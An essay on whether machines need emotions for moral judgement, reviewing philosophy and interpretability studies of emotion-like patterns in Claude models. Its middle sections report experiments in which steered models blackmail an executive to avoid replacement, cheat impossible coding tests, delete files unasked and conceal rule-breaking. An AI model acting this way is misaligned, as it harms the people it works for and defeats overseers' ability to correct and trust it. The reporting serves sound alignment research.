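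Explicit principles might correct a bad upbringing. Wendell Wallach, Stan Franklin and Colin Allen explored this idea in 2010 using LIDA, a general model of human cognition. According to Pontier and Hoorn, the three wanted to combine flexible, learned reactions with principles for evaluating the machine's choices. They argued that even a machine that followed strict duties or tried to maximise happiness might need emotional intuition, a sense of self and an understanding of other minds. In such a system, contempt for people who get hit could conflict with a principle that everyone's pain matters equally. But the moral part of the model was not fully implemented by 2012, and the proposal leaves open the hard problem of when the machine should follow the principle and when, as with Huck Finn, it should follow the feeling.

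Yoshida and Man's food-sharing agents are a more recent and much simpler example of learning with something like empathy. The researchers built in the agents' basic concern for a partner, and the agents learned when the partner needed food.

### Scheutz's dilemma

Even if emotions would help machines to judge, there may be moral reasons not to build machines that have them. But Scheutz concludes in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents* that robots without emotional responses will inevitably harm people. In one example, a robot helps an elderly woman out of bed while she is in pain. The robot can do this without empathy, but she may take its lack of expression to mean that it does not care.

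Giving robots such responses could also do harm. If a robot only pretends to have emotions, people may become attached to something that has no feelings for them, and the robot could exploit their attachment. If it has real emotions, it may be able to suffer. Scheutz compares building such a robot to having a child, which also creates someone who can suffer. Designers therefore seem to have moral reasons both to give robots affect and not to.

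Scheutz argues that developing robots with affect is the lesser evil, partly because emotion could help them make ethical decisions. A robot that tried to calculate all the consequences of its actions would need far too much information and time, and fixed rules like those in Arkin's governor would fail in situations the designers had not foreseen. Affect gives an agent a quick measure of how good or bad its situation is, which may be good enough when there is no time for anything better.

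This is a reasonable case for some kind of fast alarm, but a fast alarm is not necessarily accurate. It is most useful in an emergency, for instance if the woman collapses. The pills in the sewing box are less urgent, so the assistant has time to ask her why she stopped taking them. Scheutz's argument also depends on how closely useful emotion is tied to suffering. He thinks a robot would ultimately need affective processes of its own to respond properly to people's emotions. If those processes can work without being felt, a robot might get the benefits without being able to suffer, though people could still become attached to it.

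## Emotion-like states in language models and their effect on moral choices

The designers of Moral Coppélia and of Arkin's robot chose which emotions their machines would have and how much each would count. Nobody made those choices for language models, but researchers have found patterns inside them that correspond to emotions and influence what they do, including whether they blackmail someone.

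### Why human text might produce them

People wrote most of the text that a language model learns to predict, and what people write depends on how they feel. An angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one, and a guilty character in a novel makes different choices from one who feels vindicated. Tracking emotions helps a model predict text, so training may produce internal states that track them, even if no engineer intended it. A model probably also represents hunger and tiredness for the same reason.

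Developers then train the model to respond as a particular character, usually a helpful assistant. They cannot anticipate every situation, so the model may fill the gaps with what it has learned about people. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, gives this explanation in *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026). The paper compares the model to a method actor, whose ideas about a character's feelings affect how he plays the part. An artificial assistant that found the hidden pills might behave like a worried carer because the model has learned how worried carers behave.

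A language model might represent emotions only to understand other people's, as a novelist can imagine a murderer's rage in detail without becoming more violent. To find out whether these representations affect the model's own choices, researchers have to change them and see whether the choices change too.

### Finding patterns for 171 emotions

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of Anthropic's most capable models. They listed 171 emotion words, from "happy" to "brooding", and had Claude write 1,200 short stories for each, 12 on each of 100 topics, such as a tenant receiving an eviction notice. The stories had to convey the emotion through behaviour, thoughts and dialogue, without naming it.

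The researchers then fed the stories back into the model. As a model processes text, each word or part of a word produces a long list of numbers at every stage, which one can think of as the model's activity. For each emotion, they averaged the activity across its stories and subtracted the average for all the emotions:

Pattern for desperation = average activity in desperate stories − average activity across all emotions

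Finally, they removed whatever varied most in a set of emotionally neutral dialogues, since that probably had nothing to do with emotion.

The patterns passed several checks. In a large collection of other documents, each was most active in passages about the corresponding emotion. They also responded to the meaning of a text as a whole. In one test, a user says that some Tylenol has taken all the pain away and that they feel great and would like help getting more. When the researchers raised the stated dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" pattern became more active just before Claude's reply, although the user sounded equally cheerful. The pattern tracked the danger rather than the user's mood. In this respect it is closer to the perception of danger that Döring describes than a counter of missed doses would be.

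Similar emotions had similar patterns. The patterns varied mainly with how pleasant and how intense the emotions were, and this variation correlated with people's ratings at 0.81 for pleasantness and 0.66 for intensity. Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising, because a much simpler model of word meanings might show the same thing.

Other models have such patterns too. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) used images to extract them from three models that process both pictures and text. Adding an emotion's pattern made the models more likely to identify that emotion and, on average, less likely to identify others. However, recognising an emotion is a different task from making a choice under its influence.

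### What Claude would rather do

To test the effect on choices, Sofroniew and colleagues used steering, which means adding a pattern to the model's activity while it works. They first measured Claude's preferences by asking it to choose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, and used the answers to give each activity a chess-style rating. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, putting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people of their savings 583.

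Activities that activated the "blissful" pattern tended to have higher ratings (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" pattern tended to have lower ones (−0.74). Adding the blissful pattern while Claude read about an activity raised the activity's rating by 212 points on average, and adding the hostile pattern lowered it by 303. On the Elo scale used in chess, if Claude had chosen an activity half the time, it would choose it about 77 per cent of the time after a 212-point gain and about 15 per cent of the time after a 303-point loss.

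Claude's ranking looks fairly moral, but the effect of the steering does not, because the researchers added the bliss and it had nothing to do with what was good about the activity. The experiment resembles the one in which Wheatley and Haidt hypnotised people to feel disgust at the word "often". The steering shows that an emotion-like state can change how attractive something seems, whether or not the change is an improvement.

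Such steering may affect more than moral judgements. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026) identified a pattern in 14 models that represents a favourable or unfavourable stance in general. Adding it raised the models' evaluations of both moral and purely descriptive material. This was not an emotion pattern, but bliss might work in a similar way, by making Claude more favourable to whatever it is reading about.

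Steering can also affect political answers. *Auditing Emotion-Vector-Steered Political Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* gave a German voter-advice questionnaire to several small models. Positive emotions pushed one model's answers on individual policies to the left, and negative emotions pushed them to the right. Two other models gave fixed answers to 89 and 95 per cent of the questions. Steering added no information about the policies, so the change in the first model's answers is hard to defend, whatever one's politics.

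### Blackmail and impossible tests

Sofroniew and colleagues also studied choices that are more clearly wrong. In one test, Claude plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. Alex learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that Kyle, the executive in charge of the change, is having an affair. Some versions of Claude then threaten to reveal the affair unless Kyle calls off the replacement.

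In another test, Claude had to write code that met impossible requirements, such as adding up a list of numbers faster than the programming language allowed. The lists in the test all rose in regular steps, so Claude could cheat with a formula that worked for them but would give wrong answers for other lists. The honest response was to report that the requirement was unreasonable.

The researchers steered Claude with patterns only about a twentieth as strong as its typical activity:

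| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating at the addition task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Away from desperation | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible tasks, the model cheated about 5 per cent of the time under strong steering away from desperation and about 70 per cent under strong steering towards it. Steering towards calm reduced cheating from about 65 to about 10 per cent.

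The desperate pattern was also active when nobody steered the model. Its activity rose as Claude's attempts at the addition task failed, and fell once the cheating solution passed. The researchers also ran six versions of the blackmail story fifty times each, and the pattern was generally more active in the versions that led to more blackmail.

These percentages do not show how often Claude blackmails people in ordinary use. The researchers used an early version because the final one too easily detected that this was a test. Anthropic reports that the released model rarely behaves this way.

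Other emotions had less predictable effects. A little anger increased blackmail, but a lot of anger reduced it because Alex told the whole company about the affair instead. The lower blackmail rate therefore did not mean that extreme anger had improved its behaviour. Happiness and sadness both made blackmail less common, so an emotion's effect does not depend only on whether it is pleasant.

Reducing nervousness made Alex blackmail more often. Alex usually showed some concern about the ethics of blackmail even when it went ahead, but with less nervousness it became confident and expressed few moral doubts. Nervousness seems to have restrained Alex somewhat, as a conscience would. The result loosely resembles that of the patients with blunted emotions, who were more willing to push the man off the footbridge, though they at least would have done so to save five people, whereas Alex was trying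 to save itself.

### Warmth, calm and recklessness

When Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude towards happiness, love or calm, it flattered people more. Steering it away from these emotions reduced the flattery but made it harsh. The increase in flattery is a reason for developers not to make their models as calm and loving as possible.

In one conversation, a user believes that their paintings predict disasters. Claude normally suggests that the user is noticing coincidences and asks how many paintings did not come true. With the loving pattern added, it tells the user to stop fearing their "gift" and to paint hopeful scenes. A care assistant in this state might tell the woman with the sewing box that she was brave to trust her instincts about her pills, without mentioning the risk.

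Ordinary training also affects these patterns. The training that turned Claude into an assistant made its responses more brooding and reflective, and less enthusiastic or spiteful. In one test, a user had cut off family and friends, believing that only the AI understood them. The version without this training said it was honoured by the user's trust before expressing concern, while the trained version went straight to the concern. The trained version's reply is better, but the training changed many things at once, so the gloomier patterns may not be the reason.

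Calm had a different effect on a newer model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview investigated why an early version sometimes did damage while working on people's computers, such as deleting files without being asked. Adding "peaceful" or "relaxed" patterns made such actions more common. Adding patterns for frustration and paranoia made them less common, because the model reasoned more often before acting.

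The two results are compatible. Blackmail and cheating were ways to escape a difficult situation, so calm reduced the pressure to resort to them. The deletions came from carelessness, which calm could easily make worse. A relaxed nurse may be less likely to shout at a patient but more likely to misread a label. The right amount of calm or fear depends on the situation, as we would expect from the idea of a fitting emotion.

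An agent may also have a fitting emotion and not act on it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a fault had left the model without the tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A pattern for guilt and shame over wrongdoing became active as the model planned this, but it went ahead. Perhaps the guilt was too weak to stop it, or was unfitting because emptying the files was a workable solution. People also do things they feel guilty about, and their guilt is sometimes unfitting too.

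### How long the states last

Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns in Claude mostly tracked the emotion relevant to the text it was processing or about to produce. If Claude wrote a story about a grieving widow, the patterns would represent her grief, and could return to representing Claude's own reactions when the story ended. The researchers found no equivalent in Claude of the way a person who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence.

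Claude also used the same patterns for a speaker's emotions whether the speaker was Claude, a user or a fictional character, so the patterns were not specific to Claude as a speaker. It had different patterns for the emotions of the other person in the conversation.

The researchers looked for a more lasting state by training a detector on dialogues in which characters hid their emotions or talked about something else. The detector distinguished 15 emotions much better than chance in these dialogues. On ordinary documents, however, it picked out passages with little emotional content, so it had probably learned peculiarities of the dialogues. The researchers acknowledge that a lasting state may exist in a form their methods missed.

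A model can also manage without a lasting emotional state, because it can look back at what came earlier. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude two messages from someone planning an anniversary party, identical except that one said the marriage had been going well lately and the other said it had been hard. The "happy" pattern was much more active before Claude's reply to the first. The earlier words affected Claude's response even though it had not stayed happy in the meantime as a person might.

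In a long task, emotion-like states can look a lot like a mood. Anthropic describes an episode in which Mythos Preview tried 847 times to use a broken tool. Frustration peaked in the early attempts, while desperation built up gradually. The model wrote a comment in its code about a "Desperate hack". The "sorry" pattern increased towards the end, as the model drafted an apology. This could have been one lasting state or hundreds of short ones with the same cause. The difference might not matter much to someone who depended on the model's judgement during those hours.

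The model's tendencies last longer than any of these episodes, since similar patterns will probably become active again if the same model meets the same situation tomorrow. Sentimentalists who think moral judgement requires a disposition to feel, rather than a feeling at the time, might see these tendencies as something similar to that disposition. But *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that current models have a limited form of functional emotion without an emotional character. For Aristotle, a good-tempered person gets angry at the right things and for the right length of time, so a tendency to become desperate whenever a test fails does not count as a virtue, even though it is a disposition.

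### Emotions or situations

Sofroniew and colleagues call the patterns they found "functional emotions" and stress that these do not show that Claude feels anything. Others doubt that even this term is justified.

In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) doubt that Claude has emotions, but not because it lacks a body or feelings. They think emotions have two main functions, interpreting a situation and reorganising how the mind deals with it. They grant that Claude does some of the first. For the second, they give the example of fear, which narrows a person's attention, speeds up decisions and makes some memories stick, and they see no sign of such changes in Claude. They also point out that a human emotion does not have one consistent pattern in the brain, so Claude's consistent patterns look more like concepts of emotions than like emotions.

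The point about the brain seems weaker than the point about reorganisation, because a machine could have consistent patterns and still use them as people use variable ones. In making the point about reorganisation, Goldenberg and Gross were assessing only the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In Mythos Preview, negative emotions made the model deliberate more before acting, which changes how it reaches a decision as well as what it decides. This partly meets what they ask for, though fear does far more to a person.

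Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, suggests that the patterns may represent situations. On this view, the "desperate" pattern stands for something like an agent running out of options, and it resembles desperation only because people describe such situations in emotional language. Steering would then make the model continue as if it were in that situation. Peiris notes that when researchers added the "desperate" pattern in the addition task, Claude cheated but its reasoning sounded completely calm. When Mythos Preview struggled with an impossible proof, its "satisfied" pattern rose as it presented a wrong answer.

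Neither example is decisive. Desperate people can sound composed, and in the blackmail test the same steering did make Alex's reasoning frantic. People are also often satisfied with a wrong answer, since satisfaction depends on how well they think they have done. The two explanations also differ less than they seem to. Appraisal theorists think emotions arise from evaluations like "My options are running out." If a state represents this evaluation and pushes the agent towards extreme measures, it already does part of what desperation does.

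Peiris proposes checking the emotion patterns during episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed that it had broken a rule. If those patterns were inactive while patterns for concealment were active, developers who monitored only emotions would miss some of the most worrying behaviour. Desperation could still have played a part in the blackmail, just as it drives some cases of human fraud but not others.

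### When the narrator has the emotion

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, studied models' moral verdicts without looking inside the models. They took 4,678 situations on which opinions differ from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In one, someone buys a purebred puppy instead of adopting a dog from a shelter. GPT-5.1 wrote two more versions of each situation, one beginning with a phrase like "Feeling joy" and the other with one like "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated how acceptable the conduct was, from 1 to 7.

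The researchers also used 1,008 claims about what people deserve, which came in groups of four. For example, a woman might expect her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it is their anniversary or her birthday, which is reasonable, or because his brother has died or she has cheated on him, which is not. If adding an emotion made a model rate the unreasonable claims above the reasonable ones, or the other way round from before, the researchers counted this as a reversal. The results were as follows:

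| Judge | Shift with positive emotion | Shift with negative emotion | Reversals (positive / negative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 18% / 19% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 11% / 20% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 14% / 16% |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 3% / 4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 7% / 7% |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 4% / 3% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 3% / 4% |
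| Four people | +0.20 | +0.25 | not tested |

Positive emotions usually made conduct seem more acceptable and negative ones less so, but not in every model. More capable models' judgements generally shifted less. Some emotions had the opposite effect. Remorse tended to make conduct seem more acceptable, and relief could make it seem less so, perhaps because people feel relief when they have got away with something.

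Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show these systematic shifts, and so the models depart from human judgement. But their human study had only four participants, too few to show how people in general respond. Each rated three versions of 100 situations. One participant followed the models' usual pattern. Another rated conduct 0.85 points higher when the narrator had a negative emotion, and without that person the average rise of 0.25 almost disappears. The average shifts of GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash were also about as small as the participants'.

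The instructions may also have exaggerated the models' shifts. They presented all three versions together and told the models to consider how much the added emotions changed how acceptable the conduct was, so a model that kept its judgement the same might have seemed to be ignoring the question.

The bigger problem is that the narrator feels the emotion, not the judge. If the care assistant hears that the daughter threw away her mother's pills "out of compassion", she learns something about the daughter's motive, which would be expected to affect her verdict. Remorse can also matter, because someone who regrets an act may deserve less blame. All four human participants became more lenient when the narrator felt remorse. The experiment therefore mainly tests how a judge responds to information about somebody else's emotion, and some of the shifts in judgement may be reasonable.

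The reversals are harder to excuse, because joy doesn't make cheating on your boyfriend a better reason to expect dinner than having a birthday. But a model that hardly distinguished the claims to begin with could reverse them after a tiny change, so the figure for reversals partly reflects how badly the model judged before any emotion was mentioned.

A narrator's anger might still activate a model's own anger-like patterns, as an angry friend can make us angry. Researchers could test this by suppressing those patterns while the model judged. If its judgements no longer shifted with the narrator's emotion, the model would have been reacting to that emotion with something like its own. If they still shifted, the model would probably have been using the emotion as a clue.

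### Anger in a card game

In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to induce emotion in the model itself. They asked small open models to imagine a scene that would make someone angry, happy, sad or anxious, and kept the scene in the conversation while the models played the Iowa Gambling Task. Players choose 100 times from four decks of cards. Two decks pay $100 a card but lose money overall because of heavy penalties, while the other two pay $50 a card and make money overall. Psychologists invented the game to study people with the same kind of brain damage as the patients who would push the man.

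In an earlier study of people, happy players improved quickly at the start, while sad ones improved more gradually. In the models, emotion made no significant difference on average, though anger affected some of them. After a bad start, anger made GPT-oss-20b slower to switch to the better decks. In the simplest version of the game-playing program, anger led Qwen2.5-7B to settle on a deck about 11 rounds earlier and GPT-oss-20b to settle later. These differences did not consistently lead to better or worse decisions.

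The study provides little evidence about moral choices, because losing imaginary money wrongs nobody. However, it suggests that an emotional scene at the start of a conversation has a much weaker effect than steering. Ho and colleagues checked that the scenes had induced the emotions by asking the models to rate the scenes, but a model could do this well just by recognising the emotion in the text. If emotion patterns mainly track what is relevant at the moment, an angry scene may also have stopped affecting the model once it was working on the card task.

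### Driving a choice and improving it

The steering experiments show that emotion-like states can drive morally important choices in a machine, which is a large part of what the second premise requires. They do not show that these states improve the choices. Desperation made Claude's choices worse, and calm made them better in some tests and worse in others.

The source of the desperation also matters. Alex became desperate because it was about to lose its place, and the programmer because its tests kept failing. Neither was desperate out of concern for anyone it might wrong. Claude's anger is a more promising case. When a user asked for ways to keep young, poorer people spending on a game with gambling-like features, the "angry" pattern was active as Claude listed the harms, and Claude then refused to help. This looks like a fitting emotion, but Claude might have refused just as firmly without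 it.

Steering a model towards an emotion cannot show whether the emotion improves its moral judgement, because researchers add the same amount of it in every case. Giving a nurse a drug that made her anxious might lead her to ring the doctor more often, but this would not show whether her ordinary worries were a good guide. A better test would let the emotion arise naturally in some trials and suppress it in others. Researchers could tell the model a secret about heart pills in half of the cases and about vitamins in the other half. If the model could tell which secret was dangerous to keep, but lost that ability when researchers suppressed its fear, the fear would be improving its judgement.

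## Whether a judgement based on unfelt emotion is a genuine moral judgement

Suppose researchers suppressed a machine's fear-like state and found that the machine could no longer tell dangerous secrets from harmless ones. The state would then have served an important part of fear's function, but the machine might have felt nothing. According to the third premise of the argument for emotional machines, states that function as emotions do are enough for genuine moral judgement, whether or not the agent feels them.

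### Nadia and Otto

The sewing box case can be told with two different care assistants. In the first version, Nadia finds the pills and is frightened. She keeps thinking about them, remembers that the woman was dizzy last Tuesday, and wants to ring the doctor. She also feels it would be shabby to break a confidence. She concludes that it would be wrong to keep quiet unless somebody first makes sure the woman understands the risk.

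Otto reaches the same verdict in the same way, except that he has never felt anything. When he finds the pills, he enters a state that keeps his attention on them, brings back the memory of Tuesday and pushes him towards the phone. Another state holds him back. Both would fade if the pills turned out to be vitamins, just as Nadia's feelings would.

Otto is what philosophers call a zombie, an imaginary being that functions exactly like a person but has no experiences. Some philosophers think that zombies are impossible, because anything that functioned like a person would have experiences. If they are right, a machine with all of Nadia's functions would feel what she feels, and the third premise would hardly matter. Otto is still useful because he differs from Nadia only in feeling. Real machines differ from her in many ways, so we can easily blame their lack of feeling for faults that have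 another cause.

Otto does lack something, and the woman might reasonably prefer to tell her secrets to someone who feels for her. But she would want that person for sympathy, and someone who can't offer sympathy can still be a good judge.

What else he lacks depends on whether we are asking if he has formed a moral judgement, understands it, or is responsible for it. People can meet one of these conditions without meeting another. A small boy may judge that it is wrong to read his sister's diary because his mother told him so, yet have little idea why privacy matters. An eight-year-old may understand why it was cruel to leave a classmate out of a game, but we would not blame her as we would blame an adult.

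### Whether Otto has formed a judgement

AI Impacts' *Machines and Moral Judgment* describes moral judgements as the point where thought becomes practical. Otto's verdict seems to fit this description, because he thinks silence would be wrong and the thought moves him to act.

Prinz's view provides the most direct objection to the third premise. He thinks moral judgements consist of emotions, and Otto cannot feel any. But the psychological evidence does not establish Prinz's view, and the objection also assumes that emotions must be felt. Someone who thought disapproval was mainly a tendency to oppose and avoid things could agree with Prinz and still say that Otto disapproves.

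Neo-sentimentalists think a moral judgement requires only the belief that guilt or anger would be fitting, which Otto could apparently have without feeling either. The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno doubts that Otto could, in an argument that Semler (2025) discusses in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*. Rodogno imagines a blind woman with a device that identifies the light frequency of everything she touches. She can work out most of what sighted people know about colours, but she cannot fully grasp why some seem calming or cheerful, because that depends on how they look. Similarly, someone who has never had a moral emotion would miss part of what "wrong" means.

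Semler replies that it would be too strict to say the blind woman has no concept of red. She can learn that blue calms people, and might guess that red suggests anger because fire and blood are red. This seems right. Otto is also like the blind woman with the device built into her fingertips, because he has a state of his own that responds to new wrongs as anger does. This puts him in a better position than someone who has only read about anger.

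Döring's theory that emotions are perceptions of value raises a different problem, because an unfelt state may not be able to present anything to anyone. Some people with damage to the brain's visual areas have a condition called blindsight. They say they see nothing in part of their visual field, but can point to a light there much more often than chance would predict. Their answers feel like guesses to them, and it would be odd for them to believe firmly that they knew where the light was.

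However, a patient who learned that nine out of ten of these guesses were right could reasonably start to rely on them. Otto could rely on his fear-like state too if he knew that it was usually accurate. Nadia may be entitled to trust her fear without first checking its record, but this advantage is small, because fear misleads people often enough that she ought to check it too. So the need for evidence does not make feeling necessary for forming a moral judgement. If feeling is necessary, the reason must be that moral judgements partly consist of feelings.

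### Knowing what pain is like

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, gives the fullest argument that a being like Otto lacks something essential. It has roughly these steps:

1. To understand what it means to hurt someone, an agent must know from experience what pain is like.
2. An agent that feels nothing cannot value anything.
3. An agent without this understanding and without values cannot act for moral reasons, so it is not a moral agent.
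4. Algorithms feel nothing.

Véliz concludes that algorithms are not moral agents, but agency requires more than judgement. Still, if the first two steps are right, Otto might know that silence is wrong only in the way the small boy knows it is wrong to read the diary.

Véliz imagines a woman who asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie moves, but Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She thinks that some experience of pleasure and pain is enough, so someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

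Semler questions whether even that much is necessary. We can understand why it is wrong to hurt an octopus, although we cannot imagine what its suffering is like. A little experience can also make people overconfident. Someone who has been sad but never depressed may annoy a depressed friend by claiming to know how depression feels. In Semler's view, an agent could know that people in pain badly want the pain to stop, that causing pain is wrong, and how pain changes what people do, and this knowledge would be enough for the agent to work out its obligations.

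Véliz could answer that Mel and the people who worry about octopuses have all felt something bad, so they know what it is for an experience to be bad for the one who has it, and can apply this knowledge to creatures unlike themselves. Otto does not know this about any experience. He knows that people avoid pain, but avoiding something is not enough to warrant pity, since a robot vacuum cleaner avoids stairs. Pain is bad largely because of how it feels, so Otto seems not to know the fact that explains why hurting people is wrong.

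Otto does know that pain is bad because of how it feels, but he doesn't know how it feels. He is like someone who knows that a letter contains terrible news and sees how it upsets everyone who reads it, but cannot read the language. That person can understand why it would be cruel to send someone else a copy, without fully grasping the cruelty. Semler admits that an agent without consciousness might have a less rich moral understanding. He also admits that it is somewhat speculative whether such an agent could have any, because we know of no being that has moral understanding without consciousness.

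The gap also matters more for some moral questions than for others. Otto might struggle to decide whether a month of nausea is worse than a week of severe pain, and would have to rely on what people told him. But the hidden pills mainly raise questions about honesty and whose decision it is, and it is hard to see why he would need to have felt pain to understand either. Semler makes a similar point about the concepts of equality and democracy.

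Empathy raises the same issue. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities that people need for moral decisions, such as empathy. Empathy can mean either working out what someone feels or sharing the feeling, and Otto can do the first. Semler thinks this is all that moral agency requires. But psychopaths can often work out what others feel without being moved by it, so Otto also needs something that makes him respond, which by hypothesis he has.

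### Whether Otto can value anything

Véliz would deny that anything can make Otto respond in the right way. She writes that "entities that do not feel cannot value", and that for an AI without feelings, values would at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. This describes Moral Coppélia rather well. She also rejects the idea that goal-seeking machines have "drives" that could serve as motives. She thinks the word misleadingly suggests that something pulls at the machine as hunger pulls at a person.

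Semler answers that philosophers usually define a desire by what it does. Thea can want a marker to write on a whiteboard without feeling any longing for it. An agent that felt nothing could likewise want other people to be well, and might even have fewer selfish desires than we do, since it would not enjoy satisfying them.

Semler also argues that if feelings were the only source of moral motivation, people would always act for their own pleasure, which most philosophers deny. This argument is weak. Nadia's compassion feels like something, but its aim is the woman's safety. Véliz can therefore claim that moral motives have to be felt and still deny that they are selfish.

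The marker example doesn't settle the matter either, because Thea wants the marker only as a means to something else she cares about. A better example is a father with severe depression who feels nothing for his children but gets up every morning to make their breakfast, and would run into the road if one of them fell there. It would be harsh to say that he had stopped valuing them. His case shows that someone can go on valuing a thing while feeling nothing about it, but not that someone could value a thing without ever having felt anything, since he loved his children before he became ill.

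Several of Véliz's other examples concern rigidity more than feeling. An algorithm that advertises worthless college courses to poor people cannot wonder whether this is wrong and quit, and a killer robot cannot become a pacifist. She says that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons. That was a fair description of the systems she discussed, but current language models do change their verdicts when people argue with them, often too easily, and they sometimes refuse work on moral grounds. They may have this flexibility without having any feelings. If so, the college algorithm's simplicity, not its lack of feeling, explains why it could not quit.

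### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, oppose autonomous weapons with two arguments that would also apply to care assistants. The first, as set out in Philosophical Disquisitions' *Should we stop killer robots* (2015), is that machines cannot make moral judgements because they could do so only if someone could reduce moral judgement to a complete list of principles. Nobody can, because, as the philosopher John McDowell argued, any set of rules will sooner or later give an answer that strikes us as wrong.

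This argument concerns how judgements are formed and has little to do with feeling. Philosophical Disquisitions objects that a machine could learn from a large number of cases without anyone writing down the principles, as language models have since done. A trained model can still be described as a very long list of instructions, but only in the sense that a brain can be described as following the laws of physics, and that description doesn't show that morality can be reduced to rules.

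Their other argument does not depend on how engineers build the machine:

1. Whoever makes a life-or-death decision should make it for the right reasons.
2. To act for a reason, an agent must take some fact as a reason. This involves an attitude such as believing that the fact counts in favour of the action, or noticing the fact because of something the agent wants.
3. Machines cannot have such attitudes.

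The argument's conclusion is that machines should not make these decisions. Simpson (2024), in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, points out that this is meant to hold even if machines' decisions become as good as ours, but considers the argument unsound.

Purves and his co-authors support the first premise with examples of human soldiers. A racist joins the army in a just war because he hates the enemy's ethnic group, but he obeys the laws of war and kills only legitimate targets. We still think something is badly wrong with what he does. They say the same of a sociopath who is not moved by moral considerations.

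The racist is a poor comparison for a machine, because he has a terrible reason and the machine supposedly has none. *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?* uses this difference to reply that soldiers sometimes act from hatred or revenge, so a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reasons may be morally preferable to soldiers who will probably, but not certainly, act for the right ones.

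The sociopath seems closer, but it is unclear what he lacks. Purves and colleagues assume that sociopaths cannot appreciate moral reasons, but they acknowledge that the evidence also fits the view that sociopaths recognise moral facts and are not moved by them. If the second view is right, Otto does not share the sociopath's problem, because Otto's verdict does move him.

The third premise is false of Otto unless beliefs and desires have to be felt. Beliefs do not seem to have to be felt. To use Semler's example, most people have believed for years that Switzerland is a country without that belief feeling like anything. Semler argues that if an agent helps a stranger because it believes helping is right and wants to do what is right, it has acted for a moral reason even if it is not conscious.

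The pills example suggests a more basic difficulty. Suppose a third assistant, Greta, rings the doctor because she is terrified that the family will sue her. She feels her fear intensely, but it is the wrong reason to ring. Otto acts for the right reason, ringing because the woman may not understand the risk, and would not have rung if she had shown that she did. Whether an agent acts for the right reasons seems to depend on which facts its decision responds to, and a feeling can respond to the wrong ones.

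Existing machines are a different matter, because it is often hard to tell which facts they respond to. Those who raise the objection also accept that other considerations could outweigh it if machines made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Philosophical Disquisitions gives the example of a soldier who has sound moral judgement but picks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine that has no moral judgement but does so 5 per cent of the time. It would be reasonable to send the machine, but its accuracy would not make its choices moral judgements.

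### Guilt and answerability

Suppose Nadia and Otto had both kept quiet, and both women had collapsed. Nadia would feel dreadful. Otto would feel nothing, and many people would conclude that he could not be held responsible for keeping quiet. They might argue that only someone who can feel guilt can really accept blame, and only someone who can suffer can be punished. Véliz thinks locking up a robot would be just for show, because losing freedom punishes only someone who values it.

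In *Killer robots*, Robert Sparrow used a related argument against autonomous weapons. He asked who would be responsible if one of them committed a war crime, and found no satisfactory answer. The programmers may have warned everyone that the weapon could choose the wrong target, and the commanding officer's orders do not determine what it does. That leaves the machine, but Sparrow thinks we cannot punish something that does not suffer.

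The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* replies that guilt is at least partly a way of correcting mistakes. It proposes giving robots "machine guilt", a state that would represent what the robot had done wrong and how serious it was, and make the robot revise its view of similar actions. This state would not have to be painful. Blaming the robot would then have a point, because blame is meant, among other things, to mark an act as wrong and get the wrongdoer to acknowledge it. People could even disable the robot to express condemnation. This might not strictly be punishment, because the robot could not suffer, but it could still teach the robot something and show that the victim mattered.

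Machine guilt would do more than the guilt variable in Arkin's simulated helicopter, which could only switch off weapons, but it would still lack part of what people want from a wrongdoer. If Otto tells the woman's daughter that he was wrong, explains why, and promises to do better, she may think that apologising did not hurt him at all. She need not want him to suffer for its own sake. She may want to know that her mother mattered to him, and in people the pain of guilt is good evidence of that. The Gradient is therefore too quick to dismiss the wish to see wrongdoers in pain as sadistic.

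Otto could give her other evidence by visiting the hospital every day, giving up things he wanted in order to help, and checking on the woman long after anyone expected him to. Semler imagines a zombie that explains why it was wrong to harm someone and offers to compensate the victim, and sees no clear reason to deny that it is responsible. Semler accepts, though, that this will not convince people who put emotions at the centre of responsibility. On their view, holding someone responsible partly means resenting what they did and expecting them to feel it. This seems to be the best argument that Otto lacks something that matters morally.

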